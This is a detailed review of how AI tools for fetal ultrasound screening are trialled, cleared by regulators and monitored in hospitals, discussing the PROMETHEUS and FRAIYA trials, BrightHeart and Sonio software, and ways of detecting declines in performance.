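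The safest way to start is to run the software silently, so that its results don't affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study in which Google's mammography software processed 9,266 cases this way at 12 NHS sites. The software ran properly, but the data had shifted and it needed a new threshold, which the team learned before any woman was wrongly called back. In prenatal care, researchers also need a rule for handling flags that nobody in the clinic sees. A specialist could review them within a few days, while there is still time to recall the woman.

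Paired comparisons are easy in mammography because two teams can read the same X-ray. In ultrasound, someone has to scan the woman again, and the fetus may have moved. Paired studies are easiest when the correct answer is known soon after the scan. *The performance of sonographic antenatal birth weight assessment assisted with artificial intelligence* (Horky, Wasenitz and colleagues, 2025) compared weight estimates by two doctors and an AI tool for fetuses whose mothers were about to have a planned caesarean.

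Randomising individual women is the most reliable way to separate the tool's effect from other influences. But using the tool for some women may change how a sonographer scans others without it, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Randomising whole clinics avoids this, but results from the same clinic tend to be similar, so each case adds less information. If 20 clinics each scan 50 affected fetuses and the correlation between results at the same clinic is only 0.02, the 1,000 cases provide as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.02), or about 505, independent cases. In a *stepped wedge* trial, all the clinics start without the tool and adopt it one at a time in random order. Every clinic eventually gets it, but researchers have to separate its effect from any general improvement over the same months.

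### PROMETHEUS

Day and colleagues ran PROMETHEUS at a London teaching hospital in 2022 and 2023. They describe it as the first randomised trial of AI-assisted fetal screening to include abnormal fetuses. On a typical study day, they invited two women with healthy fetuses, one whose fetus had congenital heart disease (CHD), and two sonographers. A random draw decided which sonographer used the AI, and both sonographers scanned each woman. The trial included 58 sonographers and 78 women, 26 of whom were carrying a fetus with CHD.

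The AI ran on a computer attached to the scanner. It recognised 13 standard views in the live video, saved pictures of them and took four measurements, while a tablet showed the sonographer which views it had captured. It did not assess whether the heart was normal. At the end, the sonographer checked the saved pictures, wrote a report, and chose between ordinary care, a repeat scan and a referral. A scan counted as positive for CHD if she described a heart view as abnormal or not seen and also referred the woman to a specialist.

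| | With AI | Without AI | Difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CHD | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | +3.8 points (−18.9 to +26.6) |
| Specificity for CHD | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) | +7.7 points (−0.6 to +16.0) |
| Sensitivity for any malformation | 24 of 27 (88.9%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | +7.4 points (−15.9 to +30.7) |
| Specificity for any malformation | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 47 of 51 (92.2%) | +5.9 points (−3.8 to +15.5) |
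| Median scan time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 9.3 minutes shorter on average (7.4 to 11.1) |

The intervals for accuracy are 97.5% intervals, slightly wider than usual because the trial had two main outcomes. The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 25 points, and the AI-assisted scan met it on both sensitivity and specificity. With that margin, sensitivity could have fallen from 80% to 55% and still counted as no worse, which would mean 25 more missed defects in the clinic of 10,000. The interval the team found still allows for about 19.

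The sensitivity result depends on very few fetuses. The published interval exactly matches the one given by the formula for paired data if both sonographers found the defect in 17 fetuses, only the one using AI found it in four, only the one without AI found it in three, and both missed it in two. On those counts, the sonographers disagreed on seven fetuses, and the one using AI found one more defect. If the two methods disagree that often in general, a trial would need roughly 850 affected fetuses to establish non-inferiority with a margin of five percentage points.

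#### Which result the abstract reports

The paper's methods section defines the main outcome as the detection of CHD, but the abstract gives the figures for any malformation, 88.9% against 81.5%, which make the AI's advantage look about twice as large as the CHD figures do. This choice has some basis in the original plan, since the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022), lists the main outcome as detection of "fetal anomaly". The entry also includes the hypothesis that AI would improve detection, whereas the published analysis tests only whether detection got much worse. However, the team agreed its statistical plan before collecting any data.

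The broader analysis also counts some lucky referrals as correct results for AI-assisted scans. It adds only one affected fetus, with a malformation outside the heart that both sonographers spotted, yet the number of correct results with AI rises by three. In the other two cases, the sonographer apparently missed the heart defect but referred the fetus for something else. During AI-assisted scans, sonographers suspected four malformations outside the heart, including a cleft lip, that experts later ruled out, and three of those four fetuses also had CHD. Based on the published counts, at least one of the extra correct results probably came from such a mistaken suspicion. Sonographers scanning without AI raised no mistaken suspicions outside the heart.

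#### Who was scanned, and by whom

Clinicians had already diagnosed CHD in all 26 affected fetuses, so the trial included none of the defects that screening misses. The team had little choice, because women from ordinary screening would have had no reliable diagnosis to compare with. But a tool meant to reduce missed diagnoses has to detect the defects that sonographers currently overlook.

The fetuses also averaged about 25 weeks rather than 20, so their hearts were larger and easier to examine. Half of the 26 had a right-sided or double aortic arch or a duplicated vein as their main defect. Only one had hypoplastic left heart syndrome, partly because the team did not invite women who planned a termination. Sensitivity in this group is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity for defects that need surgery soon after birth.

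The sonographers knew that a fetus might have a malformation, but not that the trial was about the heart. Those without AI wrongly suspected CHD in four of 52 healthy fetuses. At that rate, the clinic of 10,000 would have about 760 false alarms, whereas Cochrane's estimate for ordinary scans implies about 21. The AI's apparent advantage in specificity is therefore an advantage over unusually suspicious sonographers, which suggests that the laboratory effect can also occur in live scans of real patients.

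Day and colleagues also used one model of scanner at one hospital, and the time saved with other scanners depends on how well the tool recognises views on those machines.

#### Time, effort and saved pictures

The shorter scan is the trial's firmest result. Reporting time, which included choosing pictures on the tablet, was about the same in both groups, so the AI did not just move work from scanning to reporting. In an earlier pilot, the team found that the time saved matched the periods when a sonographer normally freezes the screen to measure and save.

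In ordinary clinics, the saving may be smaller. The trial's protocol called for sonographers without AI to take each of the four measurements three times, and the paper acknowledges that many normally take them only once. The trial also doesn't show how the extra minutes would be used. Sonographers could spend longer examining the fetal heart, or managers could book more women each day.

Sonographers using the AI also found the work less demanding. Their median score on a standard workload questionnaire was 35, compared with 46.5 for those not using it. The sonographers knew which method they were using, which can bias ratings of effort more easily than measurements of time.

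The results for the saved pictures were less favourable. Experts who did not know which method had produced each picture rated the AI's choices lower than the sonographers'. Later software that picked the best of the AI's saved frames closed the gap for many views but not all. The difference matters wherever someone reviews the pictures afterwards. A study on stored scans would not have revealed it, because sonographers would have saved all the pictures.

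Day and colleagues caution that the trial could detect only large differences in accuracy, that smaller ones might matter clinically, and that nobody has yet tested the tool in an unselected population. They also call the results reassuring about automation bias, but the trial could hardly test that, because the tool offered no diagnosis for a sonographer to accept too readily.

### BrightHeart's software in a New York practice

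BrightHeart's software looks for signs of disease. Lam-Rachlin's team, whose abstract appears in *Oral Concurrent Session 6*, used it on consecutive scans at a specialist prenatal centre over seven months. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Jennifer Lam-Rachlin, MD, discusses AI software* (2026), sonographers sent clips to the company's cloud service while scanning and usually had the analysis before they finished, so they could take a second look while the woman was still in the room.

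Of the 1,253 fetuses, 11 had non-severe CHD, four had severe CHD and two had an abnormality outside the heart that affected it. The software flagged all four severe cases and both fetuses with an abnormality outside the heart. It did not flag 1,198 of the 1,236 fetuses without a heart abnormality, a specificity of 96.9%. The abstract gives 96.7%, a difference of about three fetuses. The abstract does not report how many of the 11 non-severe cases the software flagged.

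The software flagged all four severe defects, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity of 40% to 100%. If it caught only 40% of severe defects, it would still flag four in a row 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), just above the 2.5% cutoff for the interval's lower end. Raising the lower end to 90% would take about 35 severe cases without a miss, which would take five years at this centre's rate of four in seven months.

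The specificity is much better established, though it depends on how the clinic scans. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that the share of scans containing the heart clips the software needs rose from 77% at first to more than 90% by the fourth month, and that the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in the period when the share was higher. The clinic of 10,000 would have about 300 false alarms at the rate for the whole study and about 150 at the later rate. Choosing the best period after seeing the data tends to make a tool look better than it is, so it is safer to plan for about 300.

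The same group's before-and-after comparison probably includes many of the same scans. Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues (2026), in *Poster Session 3*, analysed 1,449 scans in three phases: without AI, with a tool that checked whether the heart views were complete, and with the flagging tool as well. The share of complete scans rose from 59.5% to 91.0% within two months of introducing the tool. The software flagged 4.8% of normal hearts when sonographers could not see its findings and 1.5% when they could. Average scan time did not change significantly.

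The first result is the best evidence so far that AI can change what sonographers record. But a scan counts as "complete" here if it contains the clips the software needs. If a sonographer used to watch the outflow tracts carefully and save a still picture, saving clips instead would change her scans from incomplete to complete, even if she saw the same thing both times.

The fall in false alarms has at least two possible explanations. Sonographers may have taken clearer pictures, as the team suggests, or they may have re-recorded flagged views until the flags disappeared. Re-recording is a good way to deal with a false alarm, but it could also lead a sonographer to dismiss a correct one, and there were too few severe cases for the team to have noticed. With no group scanned without AI over the same months, the team also can't exclude ordinary causes, such as staff becoming more careful because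 they knew someone was counting.

### FRAIYA

FRAIYA, the largest trial under way in prenatal screening, comes from the group behind PROMETHEUS. It randomises women at their routine mid-pregnancy scan, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier trial. ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026) gives a target of 9,566 women. Half have the usual scan. The other half have a scan with FraiyaScan, which captures views and measurements, and the recording then gets a second review with the help of another tool, FraiyaDetect. The Health Research Authority's *Fraiya study version 1* describes the reviewers as independent experts. The team had already reused the PROMETHEUS recordings to develop this kind of remote review in *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*.

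The trial's two main outcomes are the length of the scan and the share of malformations found. It also records referrals, repeat scans and the share of referrals that prove correct, and it includes a cost study. The group having the usual scan will therefore help fill a gap in English data on how often sonographers raise false alarms.

Recruitment started later than planned. In 2025, King's College London's *Spinout team awarded £1.75 million NIHR grant for AI-powered fetal ultrasound trial* announced that the trial would start that November and have results in early 2027. The registry dates the first enrolment to 8 April 2026, and in late May King's College London's *King's spinout launches study into AI-assisted ultrasound scans* (2026) reported that the team was scanning its first participants. The registry, last edited in June 2026, lists the trial as recruiting until 5 April 2027 and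 finishing on 30 June 2027. These dates conflict because the trial follows each baby until six weeks after birth, about 26 weeks after the scan, so the last babies would reach that age in October 2027.

Even at full size, FRAIYA can detect only a large improvement. King's puts the rate of congenital abnormalities at roughly 2% of pregnancies, which would mean about 96 affected fetuses in each group. The true number may be lower because the trial excludes women with a known abnormality or a high-risk pregnancy. With 96 in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of showing a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70%, but would probably miss a rise to 60%. For CHD alone, each group would have about 48 affected fetuses.

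If detection rises, the trial won't show how much of the gain came from AI. Only women in the AI group get a second expert opinion, which might find more defects even without the software. A third group, with ordinary scans and an unaided expert review, would have separated the two effects but required thousands more women. Measuring the combined effect may be more useful to the NHS in practice, since it would be buying the software and the expert review together.

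The six-week follow-up again raises the problem of differential verification. If the expert review finds a small hole between the ventricles, a specialist will confirm it, but the same hole in a baby from the other group may go unnoticed at six weeks. This makes the usual scan look more sensitive than it is. Counting every extra diagnosis as a benefit would be the opposite mistake, because many small holes close without treatment.

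The trial's leader, Reza Razavi, is co-founder and chief executive of Fraiya, the company that makes both tools. Public money funds the trial, and an academic trials unit provides the randomisation, which limits the company's influence on who gets which scan. Deciding whether a doubtful finding counts as a malformation requires more judgement, so the people deciding should not know which scan the woman had.

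### Smaller and planned studies

Outside CHD, most prospective prenatal studies have compared measurements, as in the tests of gestational-age tools. Work on image quality bears more directly on which images sonographers save. *Effectiveness and clinical impact of using deep learning for first-trimester fetal ultrasound* (2025), from a group that includes researchers at Macao Polytechnic University, describes a tool that grades an image in 0.05 seconds, compared with more than 20 seconds for experts. That is fast enough to use during the scan, but a trial would have to show that sonographers retake the images it rejects.

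*Prenatal detection of congenital heart defects*, the protocol for an international project called CAIFE, lists the retrospective design of published studies as one reason AI for the fetal heart is not yet accurate enough for practical use. CAIFE aims to develop models that work in real time, so a trial of its own tool would come later.

### Counting missed disease

Breast screening has the kind of trial that prenatal AI lacks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

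The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was just below that limit of 1.20. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

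Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers added 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76), or 74%, without.

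The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group, so the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 would probably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Every additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, but only the interval cancer count directly measures how many women had a clear result and then fell ill.

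Researchers could compare women scanned with and without AI by counting, per 1,000 women in each group, the babies whose serious heart defects were first diagnosed after birth. Most of these cases could be found in surgery and death records, so the tool's output would have little influence on the count, and detecting more harmless holes in the heart would not lower it. Researchers would need to count false alarms separately, including any pregnancy that ended because of one.

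A trial that counted deaths would be more persuasive but is hardly feasible. Suppose 3 in 1,000 fetuses have severe CHD, sonographers miss half of them, and AI finds a third of those misses. AI would then add five diagnoses per 10,000 scans. If each one lowered the baby's risk of dying before surgery from 3.0% to 0.3%, the figures D'Alberti and colleagues cite, AI would prevent about one death per 75,000 scans. Babies diagnosed before birth may also differ from the others in ways that affect survival.

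Missed severe defects are common enough for a large trial to measure. On the same assumptions, the scan would miss a severe defect in 1.5 babies per 1,000, close to the rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 in the Swedish control group. A trial would need to randomise about 160,000 women individually to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in misses with AI. England scans nearly that many women in a quarter. FRAIYA's control group would be expected to include about seven babies with a missed severe defect.

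## Clearance, local checks and monitoring in use

Hospitals can already buy AI tools for fetal scans, although results from FRAIYA and similar trials are not yet available. Regulators decide whether a company may sell a tool and for what purpose, but they don't test it on each hospital's scanners and patients. The hospital has to do that itself and monitor the tool for any decline in performance.

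### What clearance in the United States means

Sonio and BrightHeart both used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the *predicate*. According to the FDA summaries, Sonio's predicate was Koios DS, which assesses breast lumps and thyroid nodules on ultrasound, and the predicate for BrightHeart's first version was EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease in adults.

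Neither predicate has anything to do with fetuses. Choosing them put both tools in a class meant for software that assesses possible cancers. That class's rules required Sonio to test its software alone and to show that doctors did better with it than without it. The choice of predicate therefore affected which tests the companies ran more than how good the results had to be.

Sonio tested the software on 8,745 images from 1,115 examinations at 75 sites. Overall sensitivity was 93.2% and specificity was 90.8%, but both varied by type of abnormality. Sensitivity was 87.7% for great vessels in the wrong position, and specificity was 81.5% for abnormalities of the three vessels near the heart. Both summaries also report the reader studies described earlier.

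The summaries, which the companies write and the FDA publishes, report no predictive value for ordinary screening and no follow-up after birth. Clearance therefore shows that the software recognises certain findings on stored scans and that doctors recognised more of them with its help, but not that a clinic using it will find more heart defects. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, has noted that prospective trials of AI devices are still relatively scarce.

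Each clearance also covers a particular use. The table includes BrightHeart's view-finding tool, which the FDA cleared separately.

| | Sonio Suspect | BrightHeart flagging tool | BrightHeart view-finding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA file | K243614 | K242342, updated as K252294 | K251456 |
| Weeks of pregnancy | 11–41 | 18–24 | 18 or later |
| What it analyses | Still images | Clips with three heart views | Images and clips |
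| Intended users | Doctors who interpret scans | Doctors who interpret scans | Trained staff, including sonographers |
| Scanner makers tested | GE, Philips, Samsung, Canon | GE, Philips, Samsung, Fujifilm, Toshiba | GE, Philips, Samsung, Siemens |
| Stated exclusions | None for twins | Multiple pregnancies, heterotaxy | Multiple pregnancies |

A clinic with Siemens scanners could use BrightHeart's view-finding tool within its stated limits, but not its flagging tool. The summaries of BrightHeart's tools report consistent results across most subgroups but don't give the figures. Sonio also tested subgroups, including makes of scanner, and puts the detailed results in its user manual, where a hospital can look up the results for its own scanner.

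In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology AI from this review, including the class that contains both flagging tools. One reason, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that the agency had put every application for one type of product on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. The agency also rejected the argument that users would readily notice errors, since a doctor often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the software gives its answer. That applies even more to fetal hearts, where the true diagnosis may come months later. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited the limits of monitoring after sale.

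### The rules in the EU and the UK

In the EU, medical software needs a CE mark, and an outside organisation called a *notified body* must first assess all but the lowest-risk products. BrightHeart's *Product Regulatory Information*, updated in November 2026, lists its flagging tool and a newer view-finding tool as class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. The newer tool has features that the company does not yet sell in the United States, so the American test results may not apply to the European product. The page gives no accuracy figures.

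The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties. The European Commission counts AI products as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment, and this includes both BrightHeart tools. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules for these products apply from 2 August 2028.

That date comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July. It makes the AI Act checks part of the existing device assessment and requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act duties may be limited because device law already gives equal protection. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Council and the Parliament did not accept the Commission's proposal to remove medical devices from most of the Act. Hospitals already have one duty under the Act, which is to support their staff's understanding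 of the AI they use.

The device rules may change too. The European Parliament (2025) summarises a Commission proposal to simplify them and reduce the burden on manufacturers.

Great Britain has its own device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and accepts many CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements. Since June 2025 it has had stricter rules on how manufacturers monitor products after sale. The AI Act does not apply there. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

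### Before switching a tool on

The hospital should first compare the tool's intended use with what its staff do. English sonographers read the heart themselves, whereas the American clearances for both flagging tools are for doctors. The English programme doesn't require clinics to save pictures of the heart, but BrightHeart's flagging tool needs clips of three heart views. A clinic that bought it would have to change how its sonographers record scans, and probably allow time for that.

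The next step is to run the tool silently. In two months, the clinic that scans 10,000 women a year would collect about 1,650 scans of healthy fetuses. That is enough to estimate a specificity of 96% to within about one percentage point, and to count the scans that the tool can't analyse. But the clinic would scan only about 17 fetuses with CHD in that time, five of them with severe CHD, so to check sensitivity the hospital needs archived scans of babies with known defects, taken on its current scanners. The archive should include defects that the sonographers missed, because otherwise the test would cover only defects that sonographers already find.

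Then the hospital has to compare the number of alarms with the places available for referrals. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a threshold that gives a sensitivity of 95% produces 396 false alarms a year, or nearly eight a week. If the fetal heart clinic can see only two more healthy fetuses a week, the threshold has to change to bring the false-alarm rate down to about 1%, which lowers sensitivity to 86%.

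But a hospital may not be able to choose the threshold. The FDA summaries describe fixed categories such as "suspected" and "not suspected", with no way for the user to adjust them. In that case the hospital can change what happens after an alarm. A second sonographer could re-examine the heart before the woman leaves, and refer her only if it still looks doubtful. This reduces referrals, but staff may dismiss a correct alarm, so the hospital should record every alarm that staff overrule.

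Someone also has to be responsible for each alarm. The sonographer can look again within minutes if the result arrives while the woman is still on the couch, but if it arrives an hour later, somebody has to notice it and call her back. English clinics have a target of three to five working days for a specialist appointment once they suspect a condition, so they need to decide whether an alarm from the software counts as suspicion or whether a sonographer has to agree first. A written procedure should cover these decisions, inconclusive results and days when the software is down.

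The American College of Radiology (ACR) wants hospitals to run quality programmes for AI before, during and after its introduction, and is considering an accreditation scheme for them.

### Early signals

Once the tool is in use, the clinic can count alarms every month without waiting for the babies to be born. With 833 scans a month, it should see about 41 alarms under the bell-curve model. With only chance variation, the count would fall between about 29 and 53 in most months. The table shows what three changes to the images would do.

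| Change | Alarms a month | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 95% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 195 | More than 99% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 9 | 74% |
| Blurring lowers the average score of affected hearts from 3.4 to 2 | 38 | 60% |

Staff would notice the first two changes within weeks. They would miss the blurring, which does the most harm, because affected fetuses are so rare that losing a third of the correct alarms hardly changes the total number of alarms.

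For this reason the clinic should also log the share of scans that the tool can't analyse and simple image statistics, such as sharpness, brightness and the number of clips per scan. A drop in sharpness after a change of scanner settings might be the only early sign of the blurring in the example. Such signals show that something has changed, but not why or whether the tool has become less accurate. The fall in alarms at the New York practice that Lam‐Rachlin and colleagues studied is one such signal.

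### How long a fall in sensitivity stays hidden

A clinic can measure the tool's sensitivity only once it knows which babies had a defect. Suppose the tool normally flags 90% of severe heart defects, which affect 3 in every 1,000 fetuses, and the clinic scans an average of 2.5 affected fetuses a month. After each scan, it has to wait about 4.5 months for the birth and another 12 months for defects that appear late, or roughly 17 months in all.

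The table shows how long it would take, from the day sensitivity drops, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a test that raises a false alert 5% of the time.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Severe cases needed | One clinic | Ten clinics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 270 | 125 months | 28 months |
| 80% | 80 | 49 months | 20 months |
| 70% | 25 | 27 months | 18 months |

If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a clinic that scans 2.5 affected fetuses a month would need 32 months to scan the 80 required to detect the fall, plus 17 months of waiting. In those 32 months the tool would miss about 16 severe defects instead of eight. Even a fall to 70% would take a single clinic more than two years to detect. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the clinic traces every baby and every terminated pregnancy, and that it knew the original sensitivity exactly.

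Pooling data across hospitals greatly shortens the wait, though it can hide a problem at one of them. Counting only defects diagnosed within three months of birth would bring every result forward by nine months but miss some late diagnoses. A clinic can also act without waiting for a statistical test. Each time a baby is found to have a severe defect that the tool missed, staff can retrieve the scan and check whether it included the heart views, what the tool's output was and which software version was running.

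### When the software or the scanner changes

Companies normally need a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They don't need one for changes the FDA has approved in advance under a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, their possible effects, and how the company will develop, test and release them. In June 2026, the FDA created a class of radiology measurement software that comes with such a plan (FDA, 2026).

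BrightHeart's view-finding tool has a plan for changes approved in advance. Under it, the company can retrain the network, change its thresholds, and add three makes of scanner, two heart views and new weeks of pregnancy without another application. It must test each new version on data kept separate from training, and it emails users a release note about the change. A hospital that doesn't read the email could see its alarm or refusal rate change without knowing why. No such plan appears in the summaries of the two flagging tools, and both companies applied again for their updates.

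Small technical changes can also alter results. Sonio rewrote its software in another programming language so that scanner makers could build it into their machines. According to the FDA summary from June 2026, the network's weights and thresholds stayed the same. Yet sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 92.5%, specificity from 90.8% to 90.4%, and sensitivity for unequal or missing ventricles from 90.0% to 88.2%. These drops are small, and the software still met its preset targets. But both versions processed the same test images, so chance differences between samples can't explain the drops.

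Similarly, the FDA summary for BrightHeart's update describes the algorithm as exactly the same as in the previous version but gives slightly different accuracy figures.

In the built-in version of Sonio's software, the scanner maker is responsible for the screen layout, the integration and the validation of the finished product. A hospital should ask the scanner maker for its validation results, because Sonio's own tests don't cover the finished product.

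Hospitals can check software updates with little work by keeping a fixed set of a few hundred local scans, with known diagnoses, and running every new version on it. Staff should review any scan whose result changes. This check can't detect a problem with a new scanner, because the stored images came from the old one. To check a new scanner, the hospital needs to run the software silently again or scan some women on both machines.

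### When the tool influences its own labels

Incorporation bias, in which the tool's alarms influence the reports used to judge it, is more harmful if the company also retrains the tool on those reports.

Sonographers in England find only 18.9% of cases of totally anomalous pulmonary venous connection before birth. If a tool missed this defect entirely, about four in five of the affected fetuses would have a normal report, and their scans would enter the new training set labelled as healthy hearts. Retraining on them would reinforce the tool's error. Keeping the test data separate, as BrightHeart's plan requires, would not reveal this if the test labels came from the same kind of report.

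The remedy is to take labels from records made after birth and to note for every scan whether the sonographer could see the tool's output. Hospitals could also hide the output for a small random sample of scans and have a specialist check them promptly. This would take some staff time but provide a comparison that the tool has not influenced.

### Loss of skill

*Deskilling* means that people who rely on a tool become worse at the task without it. The doctors tested by Morisset and colleagues often accepted the tool's wrong answers, which is a different problem because deskilling shows only when the tool is off.

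The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

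The prenatal studies don't show whether the same happens to sonographers. In PROMETHEUS, sonographers used the tool only on study days, and the New York study had no later period without AI. Which skills are most at risk depends on the tool. Software that saves views automatically could weaken a sonographer's ability to choose a good image, while software that flags defects could weaken the habit of checking each structure.

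Regular audits could detect a decline in how well sonographers scan without AI. In *Clinical audit for first-trimester ultrasound screening*, a hospital took a random 5% of each sonographer's cases, anonymised them and had experts grade the saved images. It audited every case from two of its 36 sonographers, who had done only 12 and 10 scans. A clinic using AI could do the same with scans from sessions where the tool is switched off. The audit included only normal singleton pregnancies, so this method measures image quality but not whether a sonographer would recognise a defect.

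### Quality control in 34 Guizhou hospitals

Kumari and Meena describe an evaluation by Zhao and colleagues of an AI quality-control system at 34 hospitals in Guizhou, China, covering 61,959 examinations and 551,144 images over 36 months. The share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%, and the other types of scan also improved substantially.

An improvement that large and sustained is unlikely to be due to chance, but the system may not have caused all of it. Staff training, new equipment or knowing that someone was checking could also have raised the figures, and Kumari and Meena's account mentions no comparison hospitals. If the software itself did the grading, sonographers may partly have learned what scores well.

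Zhao's team cautioned that nobody has yet linked the better images to better outcomes for babies. A clear image helps only if the defect is visible at that stage of pregnancy and the sonographer recognises it. Some of the improvement may also have come from staff saving better images rather than seeing more while scanning.

Even a real gain in detection would be hard to measure. Suppose sonographers find 60% of severe heart defects on scans that meet the full standard and 50% on the rest (invented figures). Raising the share of full-standard scans from 39.5% to 82.1% would then raise detection from 54% to 58%. Showing a difference that small would take about 2,100 affected fetuses, or roughly 700,000 scans, in each of the periods before and after the change. The Guizhou evaluation would have included fewer than 200 severe defects, and its hospitals would have had to trace the outcome of every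 pregnancy to count them.
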